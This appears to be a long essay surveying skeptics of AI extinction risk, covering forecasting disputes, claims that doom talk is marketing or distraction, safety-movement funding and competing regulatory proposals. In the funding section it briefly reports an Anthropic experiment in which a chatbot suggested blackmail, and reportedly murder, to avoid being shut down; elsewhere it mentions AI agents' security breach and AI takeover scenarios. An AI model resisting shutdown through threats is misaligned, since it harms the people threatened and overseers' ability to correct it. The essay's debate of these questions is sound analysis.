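| Group | Lower quarter of estimates ends at | Median | Upper quarter begins at |
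|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The top of the experts' range was at least 100 times the bottom of the superforecasters' range. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organizers offered money for persuading others. Their written reasons were mostly speculation. They discussed whether an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. A follow-up study found that many of the disagreements came from broad differences in worldview that had little to do with AI.

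Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who trusts these figures at all should prefer the superforecasters'. But when the institute checked the tournament's short-term questions in 2025, both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This removes a reason for trusting the superforecasters over the experts. It doesn't show that their extinction estimates were too low, because a forecaster can be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right about the risk of extinction.

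### Why a good record doesn't help

Forecasters normally earn trust through their records. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such scores can't identify people who exaggerate rare dangers.

Suppose the true chance of some disaster is one in a million. Ann says 1% and Ben says one in a million, and each is penalized by the square of their error. The disaster doesn't happen, so Ann's penalty is 0.01², or 0.0001, and Ben's is practically zero. They also forecast an election. Ann gives the winner a 61% chance and Ben gives 60%, so their penalties are 0.39² = 0.1521 and 0.40² = 0.16. Ann's advantage on this question is 0.0079, which offsets her penalties on 79 such disaster forecasts, each ten thousand times too high.

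Narayanan and Kapoor use a more general example. One forecaster always knows and states the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first forecaster's average advantage in Brier score is

0.01 × (0.01² ÷ 3) ≈ 0.00000033

The first 0.01 is there because the two forecasters differ on only 1% of the events, and the part in brackets is the average extra penalty on those events. Luck typically moves the score on a single question by about 0.2. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95% confident that the better forecaster would get the better score.

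They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable", which goes too far. The number is so large because the example mixes a few rare events with many ordinary ones. Someone checking the forecasts could look at the rare events alone. If somebody gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the forecasts are probably too high, because if they were right, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

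But the 300 events would have to be things like bank failures and assassinations, and predicting those accurately is weak evidence that someone understands superintelligence. So the problem with track records is again mainly the missing reference class, which better scoring rules won't fix.

Hickman (2024), an employee of the prediction site Metaculus, replied with a defense of forecasting in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman argued that stated probabilities, unlike vague warnings, let people see who is consistently right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that milestones are worth forecasting, but they warn about how those milestones are defined. They accepted the 96% chance that Metaculus users gave to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but only because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which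 they consider a poor guide to real work.

They also suspect that extinction estimates are too high. People who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules could also push estimates up, since they reward an uncertain forecaster for reporting the average of the possible values. A forecaster who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% would do best to report about 5%.

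The first two suspicions are reasonable, but the third is a mistake if the number is meant to guide a decision. Someone who has a 50% chance of facing a 10% risk, and otherwise faces almost none, faces an overall risk of about 5%.

### Acting without a good number

Safety writers can reply that governments have to act on some probability anyway. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and cut the chance of extinction by a tenth. If a government values each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, the rule is worth its cost whenever the risk is above about one in 800,000. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if it has never estimated the risk.

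Narayanan and Kapoor see this kind of calculation as the danger because, with so much at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify stopping AI development. They compare the most extreme version to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs any earthly sacrifice. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

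The weakest figure in the example is the assumption that the rule would cut the risk by a tenth. Nobody has good evidence for that either, and a badly designed rule could increase the risk. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers made a related point about asteroids. If people are certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction is close to zero, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection program. An overall probability of doom already includes guesses about what people will do, so they can't use it to decide how much they should do.

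The dispute is partly about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who want to restrict freedom, and the Jotwell reviewer Paul Ohm places it on those who predict something unprecedented. A safety writer could answer that AI companies are imposing a risk on everyone else, and that governments require a nuclear plant's builders to show that it is safe before they switch it on.

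Another reader asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether uncertainty also counts against their own position. They had written that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk". To know that, they would need to compare the likelihood of extinction with and without the restrictions, but they had just argued that nobody can estimate it reliably enough for policy. Their essay supports ignoring anyone's exact p(doom), but it gives governments no grounds for assuming that the risk is small.

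## The claim that catastrophe talk is marketing or a distraction

When nobody can calculate a risk, people have to decide whom to trust. A group of skeptics who write mostly about ethics and labor think the people warning of extinction haven't earned that trust. They mostly ask who gains if the public believes a superintelligence is coming, and spend little time on whether one could defeat humanity.

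### The ethics and labor outlets

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna host a podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, on which they read and mock the AI industry's grander claims. In *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), they went through blog posts by Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg about superhuman AI. Their book *The AI Con* calls "Doomers" and "Boosters" two sides of the same coin, because both believe that AI is inevitable and will be autonomous and powerful. It describes the evidence for the doomers' scenarios as thin or nonexistent. As alarm over AI spread in September 2026, *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) recommended the book and many other works to readers whose friends and relatives wanted reassurance.

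Timnit Gebru helped lead Google's ethical AI team until the company fired her in 2020. According to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), the reason was a paper that warned about the financial and environmental costs of LLMs and their tendency to promote racism. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where Hanna is director of research. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have traced the belief in an AI apocalypse to a group of older ideologies, which they connect to eugenics.

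Brian Merchant's newsletter, *Blood in the Machine*, shares its title with his book about the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Merchant argues that they objected to factory owners using machines to cut wages, not to the machines themselves, and he applies the same reasoning to AI. On the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, Paris Marx interviews critics of the technology industry as a whole. David Gerard spent years attacking cryptocurrency before he started *Pivot to AI*, which publishes short, scornful items on AI products that fail.

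The newsletters' writers all worry about things that are already happening. Employers use AI to replace workers or to pay them less. Developers train models on books, articles and pictures without paying the people who made them. Police forces, armies and managers use AI to watch people. A handful of companies control most of the computing power that large models need, which gives them power over everyone else. None of this requires superintelligence, and some of it doesn't require AI to work well. A translator can lose her job to a bad translation program if publishers accept its mistakes.

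### Refusing AI

Narayanan and Kapoor want institutions to adapt to AI sensibly. Many of the ethics and labor writers also defend the option of refusing it. A school can ban chatbots, a union can bargain to keep AI out of a job, and a town can turn away a data center.

Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, defended refusal in the November 2026 talk in which she objected to the phrase "normal technology". She agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about doomers, who in her view exaggerate what AI can do and tell a story in which technology has all the agency. But she thinks the word "normal" also encourages passivity, because it makes AI sound like the next step in an unstoppable march of progress. Watters draws on the historian David Noble, who studied how corporate and military interests shaped factory automation in postwar America. Noble argued that engineers align themselves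 with owners and government agencies because they cannot practice their profession otherwise. On this view, people with power choose which technologies get built, and other people could choose differently. Watters also asks what changed between Narayanan and Kapoor's book about snake oil and their essay about normal technology, since she thinks AI still doesn't work as advertised.

Watters admits that her reading may be ungenerous, and in places it is. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject technological determinism in the 2025 essay, and they never said that all AI was snake oil. But they do disagree with her about the obstacles to AI's benefits. Their new research group studies how to remove some of them, while Watters wants people to be able to keep them.

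Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology studies who also dislikes AI hype, takes a much calmer view of adoption. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), he told an audience of historians that people keep using a tool only as far as they find it useful, and that AI tools are plainly useful for historical research. He thinks people are adopting them in a boringly ordinary way. For brevity, he left aside tools that managers impose on their staff. Refusal matters most in those cases, because a call-center worker whose employer has bought an AI system can't simply stop using it.

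Refusing "AI" in general may also backfire. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that the term does not refer to one coherent thing, so protesting against it as if it were a single powerful agent reinforces the companies' hype. A patient might reasonably reject a chatbot therapist and welcome software that finds tumors. Critics can avoid this problem by naming the product and the use they refuse.

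The ethics and labor writers are least fair to safety writers when they accuse them of saying powerful AI is inevitable. The accusation fits executives who say they have to build it because somebody worse will otherwise. It doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book is a plea not to build superintelligence. Like the ethics and labor writers, they call for refusal, but of a machine that doesn't exist yet rather than of the products people use now.

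### Three separate claims

Skeptics run together several complaints about talk of catastrophe:

1. It advertises the product.
2. It draws attention away from the harm that AI already does.
3. It comes from a movement that a few rich donors fund, or it is a moral panic.

Any of these complaints could be true even if the danger were real, since an honest warning can also be good publicity or distract people from other work. So none of them contradicts a step in the risk argument. They still matter because much of the public's evidence for that argument is the word of insiders, which is weaker evidence if the insiders are advertising.

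### Doom as advertising

A company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru says that Musk, Altman and Amodei market faulty systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying to regulate themselves to escape liability under existing laws. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) introduced an interview with her by asking whether the apocalyptic story was a "massive marketing scheme" for seizing natural resources and consolidating power.

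*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares the AI industry with the tobacco industry. After scientists linked smoking to disease, cigarette executives met at a New York hotel in 1953 and decided to respond by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril, who works for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, thinks AI executives are doing something new by talking about enormous future dangers instead of disputing present ones. He remarks that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of a disaster.

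That remark also counts against him. If saying that a product could kill its customers were good for business, some other industry would probably have tried it. But AI may be an exception, because the machine's intelligence is both the supposed danger and the selling point, so the comparison with other industries can't settle the question.

Testimony from people inside the companies is more useful. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the resignation post included the sentence "This is not a marketing stunt." Coxon added that many executives choose their words in the press to sound sensible, and that the same people express fear in private. Marcus, who thinks the fear is misplaced, nevertheless treats this as good evidence that some companies really believe in the danger. Evan Hubinger's public agreement, which he cites as corroboration, came from someone still on Anthropic's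 payroll. His admission that the company had no plan for aligning a superintelligence would be a strange slogan for a business that sells itself on safety. More than 1,000 employees of AI laboratories had also endorsed slowing the pace of development in July, according to Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*

People who resign over a danger may still be biased, because they are likely to be the ones who believe in it most strongly and because a dramatic exit brings fame. Coxon's post had 173 million views by September 25. But the marketing claim in its simple form, that the insiders don't mean what they say, looks wrong for many of them. They may be sincere and still be mistaken about the danger.

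Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's S-1 filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary problem and plays the danger down "quite a lot". If the company used talk of doom to attract money, one would expect to find plenty of it in a document that investors read. He thinks Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. Coxon similarly said that executives soften their language.

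The filing isn't strong evidence about anyone's beliefs. Lawyers write these documents with lawsuits in mind, and the law requires companies to disclose serious risks whether or not their executives worry about them. Mowshowitz also takes the risk of extinction very seriously, so a warning that seems faint to him might alarm an ordinary investor. But if warnings of catastrophe are Anthropic's sales pitch, the company used them remarkably little in its largest sale.

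Parts of the industry also fund opposition to the catastrophe talk that skeptics call marketing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump back political groups that call safety advocates "doomers" and blame them for impeding American progress. These groups also say that safety advocates promote regulation that would favor Anthropic. If the groups are right, catastrophe talk could help Anthropic and hurt its competitors, so it makes little sense to call it the industry's strategy.

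Gebru's charge about self-regulation is harder to dismiss than the charge of insincerity. In September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Musk all endorsed slowing down frontier development. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will slow down only together with the rest of the industry. A company might take that position to protect its lead, or because it feared the technology and expected reckless rivals to overtake it. Outsiders can better distinguish the two by watching which binding rules a company supports, and how much those rules would hurt it, than by guessing at its motives.

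### Marcus on who got rich

In his reply to Coxon's television interview, Marcus wrote that a decade of doomer talk had, on net, made the leading AI companies "wealthier and more powerful", because venture capitalists "toss in billions more" every time somebody screams that AI will kill everyone. This claim doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He considers this concentration of power highly dangerous in itself, and suspects that the help people gave OpenAI and Anthropic may turn out to rank among humanity's worst mistakes. He adds that none of the safety work doomers have sponsored has led to a demonstrated solution to the core problem.

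The companies' early history partly supports him. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, and that he had helped DeepMind raise money and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Anthropic's founders promised to be more careful than their rivals, and its early investors included two of the most influential donors to AI safety, Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn.

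The idea that each new alarm brings in more money has much less support. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, notes that AI stocks fell during the alarm in September, although shares fall for many reasons. Anthropic did hold a record share sale ten weeks after Coxon resigned, but its revenue had grown more than thirteenfold in a year, which would have attracted investors even if nobody had mentioned extinction. To calculate the net effect, Marcus would have to know how quickly AI would have developed without the warnings, which nobody knows.

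If he is right, safety writers should, for instance, stop investing in AI companies and perhaps stop describing them as uniquely powerful. But his argument gives them no reason to think AI is any safer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who believes the danger is real, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt those companies much.

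### Distraction, tested on 10,800 people

In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes it as an example of critics who want to set the issue aside in favor of AI's immediate risks. Lennard made a similar complaint three years later. She wrote that, whatever the executives believe, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across the political spectrum.

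Talk of extinction could distract individuals or institutions. A voter who reads about it might stop caring about biased hiring software, and a parliament that holds hearings on it might have no time left for hearings on hiring software.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments that tested the effect on individuals. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines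 in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes (from 1 to 5), how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be (both from 1 to 10). The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the ratings. The figures in brackets are p-values, corrected for testing many hypotheses. A p-value is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

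| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Impact of immediate harms | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

If the headlines distracted people, the last three rows should be negative, but only one figure is. In May, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference disappeared in the larger June experiment, though that wasn't an exact replication, since the sample had no Britons and participants rated more statements. Still, one near-miss among six figures is poor evidence of distraction. In February, the headlines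 made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm.

Participants in June also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read, and thought AI was more capable of causing the immediate ones. They rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact.

The experiment is limited because it lacks the scarcity that makes distraction a problem. Reading five headlines takes a few minutes, and a person can rate every danger highly without giving anything up. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank problems against each other, which forces a choice, but their article reports effects only for the ratings.

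Safety writers welcomed the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes described existential risk as "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper, so any bias probably ran against this finding. It also advises readers to assume in general that claims of distraction are false. A plausible mechanism is that someone who has learned to distrust AI companies for one reason may more readily believe a second. The coalitions of 2026 also fit this view. The Future of Life Institute, a safety nonprofit, got labor unions and a conservative think tank to sign a declaration that called for both keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable.

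But a survey of individuals can't show what happens in parliaments, newsrooms and foundations, where time and money are limited. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes individuals from institutions, and treats the question about institutions as open.

Kayser-Bril offers some evidence on this claim. He found no mention of societal collapse among the risks of AI in a 2016 American government document or a 2021 European Commission one. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. He says that within months she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

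The order of these events fits his theory, but other causes could explain them. ChatGPT came out between the second document and the speech and would have changed officials' ideas of AI risk without help from executives. Companies also lobbied against the AI Act on grounds of cost and competitiveness. The European Union still passed the law in 2024, and much of it deals with present uses such as hiring and policing.

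Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money flowing to the opposing AI camps had polarized the field. Policymakers now treat AI safety as something to support or to fight, she said, just when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. On this account, the quarrel over doom itself can distract institutions from present harms, and people who mock doomers contribute to it too.

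Attention to extinction jumped after Coxon's resignation on September 8, 2026. Researchers could test the institutional version of the complaint by comparing the number of hearings, news stories and grants about surveillance or wages in the months before and after that date. Lennard would have a strong case if those numbers fell, while the complaint would look much weaker if they rose too.

### Who pays for the warnings

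Nirit Weiss-Blatt has done more than any other skeptic to document the funding of work on AI risk. In a Techdirt article on the "AI panic" of 2023, she counted half a billion dollars that organizations in the effective altruism movement had spent since 2014 on existential risk from AI. Most of it came from Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. By November 2025, according to Fortune (2025), her total had passed $1 billion and she had documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or a moratorium. She traced much of their money to a small circle that included Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud.

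This funding is real, and some of it now pays directly for persuasion. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects on AI safety and plans to spend $100,000 a month, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. All the videos on the channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, got about 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration in 2025 got 1.6 million. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required its video makers to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. The YouTuber Drew Spartz described making a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail buried in Anthropic's paper, after which it reached 10 million views. Safety money also went into the midterm elections, according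 to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited Weiss-Blatt's research in 2025 to argue that donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Her figures can't support that, because the billion dollars covers efforts to study the risk as well as to publicize it. Even if all of it had gone to publicity, it seems to have produced very little fear of extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that concern rises more when people hear about jobs and mental health than about extinction. In a paper with colleagues elsewhere, two of Seismic's staff concede that messages about extinction "have not produced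 sustained mobilization". They have an interest in better messaging, but it is hardly self-serving to admit that their own side's message has failed.

The largest shift came from a social media post. Johnston cites polling which suggests that AI's importance to the public rose more in the week after Coxon resigned than over the previous year. Sponsors also don't always win agreement from the people they pay. Hank Green, whose science channel ran a video that ControlAI sponsored, told reporters that he leans toward thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us".

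The donors' interests are also mixed. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a security breach by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The next wave of such funding, which Stan puts at $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies selling shares to the public. Donors whose fortunes depend on AI shares would lose money if governments took the warnings seriously enough to halt development. Their funding could therefore lead safety groups to exaggerate the danger, but it could just as easily make them gentler toward the companies, as Kokotajlo fears.

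Critics of the safety movement have backers too. Johnston, who favors regulation, used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets attacking AI safety advocates and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a doomer cult. All nine spiked right after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to AI companies' political groups, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or the White House. Johnston acknowledges that safety groups are well funded and that some prominent attackers had no known industry ties. He also chose the accounts because they were making these attacks, so his data are weak evidence about skeptics in general. Weiss-Blatt, Bender and Marcus were criticizing doomers years before the backlash.

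A claim's funding is a good reason to check it, but not to reject it unchecked. Scientists came to distrust tobacco companies' research because independent studies kept finding that cigarettes caused cancer. There are no independent studies of that kind for checking either warnings of extinction by AI or the skeptics' assurances.

Calling the alarm a moral panic doesn't avoid this difficulty. Sociologists use the term for public fear far out of proportion to a threat, so anyone who applies it has to know roughly how large the threat is. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody does. The alarm also fits poorly with the usual pattern of a panic, in which the public is terrified and the specialists are calm. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. But in a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine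 learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%. Members of the public in Hoes and Gilardi's own experiments worried more about bias, misinformation and jobs than about such outcomes.

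## What laws the skeptics want

Someone who thinks the danger of extinction is exaggerated can still want strict laws. In September 2026, Donald Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and dismissed calls for federal regulation (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). But two weeks later Marcus, who also expects humanity to survive, argued for government oversight (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026).

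The skeptics all think AI companies oversell their products, but they want different laws. Marcus wants the government to review models before release, as it reviews drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather protect whatever people might use a model to attack. The ethics and labor writers want rules for the companies and employers that are hurting people now. Weiss-Blatt opposes the AI safety movement's bills.

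### Marcus and the drug comparison

On May 16, 2023, Marcus testified before a Senate subcommittee alongside OpenAI's Sam Altman. Senator John Kennedy asked Marcus for his most important suggestions. His first, as he recalled in *When dreams for AI sanity come true*, was to check models with a large commercial impact before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration checks drugs. He also asked for an agency that would monitor models after release and could recall them, and for money to research safer kinds of AI. Altman made a similar request for an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licenses.

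Marcus's reason is mostly economic. In his book *Taming Silicon Valley*, he argues that AI companies want the public to absorb the damage their products do "without them paying a nickel" (quoted in Hendrix 2024, *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*). If a criminal clones someone's voice to fake a kidnapping, the family pays rather than the company that sold the software. A review before release would make the company pay to look for such problems. This argument doesn't depend on whether anyone builds AGI.

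Drug approval is an awkward model for a product with no fixed purpose, however. A drug company tests one treatment against one disease, while people use the same LLM to write wedding speeches and run payroll software. Rare failures also take a huge number of tests to rule out. To be 95% confident that a model does serious harm in fewer than one conversation in a million, a tester needs about three million conversations without any serious harm, because

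(1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000 ≈ 0.05

If a billion people each had one conversation a day, a model that only just met this standard could still do serious harm about 1,000 times a day.

If Marcus is right that LLMs tend to fail on cases unlike those they have seen, good results on a tester's questions are weak evidence of how they will handle the strange requests users make later. His second proposal, monitoring after release, is therefore at least as important as the first. An agency could order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it couldn't recall one that people had already downloaded.

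In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. Marcus urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it but said it wouldn't be nearly enough. The bill had no approval step, so it was much weaker than what he had asked the U.S. Senate for. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models by their size rather than how people used them.

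### From a dream to a "shambolic" policy

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that encouraged companies to let the government test their models before release. Marcus called it "a dream come true", though he claimed no credit. Less than two weeks later, in *The White House's shambolic AI policy*, he complained that making the testing voluntary defeated its purpose and that it focused too narrowly on cybersecurity.

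The order was further from his proposal than he had first suggested. Under one of its clauses, nothing in the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) concluded that this ruled out an FDA for AI, but also noted that the order set up a government benchmark for recognizing dangerous models, which a compulsory system would need. By August, Democratic senators were complaining that the voluntary system was unpredictable and its standards opaque, according to the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

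Marcus does not support every strict proposal. On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to pause AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the version they unveiled on September 23 would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Marcus had already opposed the plan on September 3, in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He agreed that the country needs an AI agency and might need a pause, perhaps for years. But he thought a permanent ban by one country would leave the United States behind, and that the bill focused too much on hypothetical risks and too little on current ones. He also thought its sponsors were naive about how hard it is to measure whether a machine is superhuman.

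Marcus preferred wording by Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre would let developers build more powerful systems only after they show "a capable independent authority" that they can align, control and oversee those systems. Marcus liked that this gives companies a standard to meet and a reason to do the research.

The two proposals are closer in practice than they sound. Marcus says nobody has solved the alignment problem, so no company could meet Aguirre's standard today. Until one could, Aguirre's rule would work like a ban on building more powerful systems. The main difference would be that an agency could lift it without a new act of Congress. Aguirre's rule also goes further than drug approval, because it applies before a company builds a system, not just before it sells one.

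### Whether states may make their own rules

Federal preemption means that a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Marcus opposed the idea, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. The White House tried again with a policy framework in March 2026. *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) pointed out that most of that framework consisted of requests for new federal laws on subjects such as child safety and fraud.

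Marcus defends the states largely because Washington has done so little, but in May 2026 he and two coauthors complained in Fortune that the country had 1,200 AI bills "and no good test for any of them". Someone with his views could accept preemption in return for a strong federal law, and Senate negotiators were discussing roughly that trade. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

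### Resilience instead of restriction

A month after the 2023 hearing, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the licensing proposals were neither feasible nor effective. They expected the cost of building a model of any given ability to keep falling. If it fell by two-thirds a year, a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.2 million in four years, and a regulator would have to watch thousands of organizations instead of a handful. Many of the best open models, which anyone can download and modify, also come from China, where American licenses don't apply. In their November 2026 post, Kapoor and colleagues still expected highly capable models to remain widely available.

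Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that safety is not a property of a model by itself. A request for a persuasive email to an employee can look the same whether it comes from a manager or a thief. The signs of fraud are in the sender's address or the link in the message, so an email filter is better placed to stop it. They therefore want to know how much an open model adds to what an attacker could already do with a search engine and existing software. If it adds little, banning it would deprive researchers and small companies of a useful tool for almost no gain in safety. The same test could justify a restriction if a model gave attackers substantially more help.

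Their third objection is that licensing can concentrate power. If only a few licensed companies may build advanced models, those companies face less competition and gain political influence. Everyone else also depends on the same few systems, so a single flaw could affect hospitals, banks and government offices at once.

Requiring approval before release is milder than limiting who may build models. A rule that covered only the most expensive models would not affect most startups, and even if capable models spread a few years later, defenders would have had those years to prepare. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time" but object to treating delay as the main defense.

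Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate the chance of catastrophe well enough to base policy on it, so they look for measures that would help in many different futures. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warned that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things "much worse" if AI turned out to be a normal technology. The harms would then resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality, and measures that protect a few large companies from competition would add to them. By contrast, secure computers and good backups make a hospital safer from both a criminal with a chatbot and a rogue AI, and the hospital can justify the expense without estimating the chance of catastrophe.

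Resilience works best against attacks that society can survive and learn from. A bank that loses money to a new kind of fraud can change its procedures. If an AI took permanent control on its first attempt, there would be no later attempt to prepare for. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that they reject such sudden scenarios and expect people to stay in control. Their policy is therefore less neutral than it looks, because it works well in most futures but badly in the one that safety writers consider most important.

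They do not want governments to do nothing, and in the same essay they make reducing uncertainty a major goal of policy. They support:

- transparency from developers
- reporting of accidents and other incidents
- protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers
- public funding for research on risks

The FRONTIER Act that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed in July 2026 contained much of this. According to *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), from Trahan's office, the bill provides for a public report on the abilities and risks of each new frontier model (one of the most advanced) and compulsory reports of serious safety incidents. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have endorsed the bill, but a law of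 this kind would help answer the questions they say nobody can answer yet.

### Workers, data and liability

The ethics and labor writers think regulators already know about plenty of harm and should deal with it. In March 2023, Gebru, Bender and two coauthors from their paper on the dangers of LLMs responded to the open letter calling for a pause. They asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data, label synthetic text and images, and answer for what their systems produce. Gebru made the drug comparison before Marcus took it to the Senate, telling *60 Minutes* that a drug company has to run trials and report side effects, while technology companies face few such duties.

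Unions want similar protection from employers. California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have stopped companies from relying entirely on software to fire or discipline someone. Testing an LLM before release would not protect those workers, because an employer can harm them with a model that works exactly as its maker intended.

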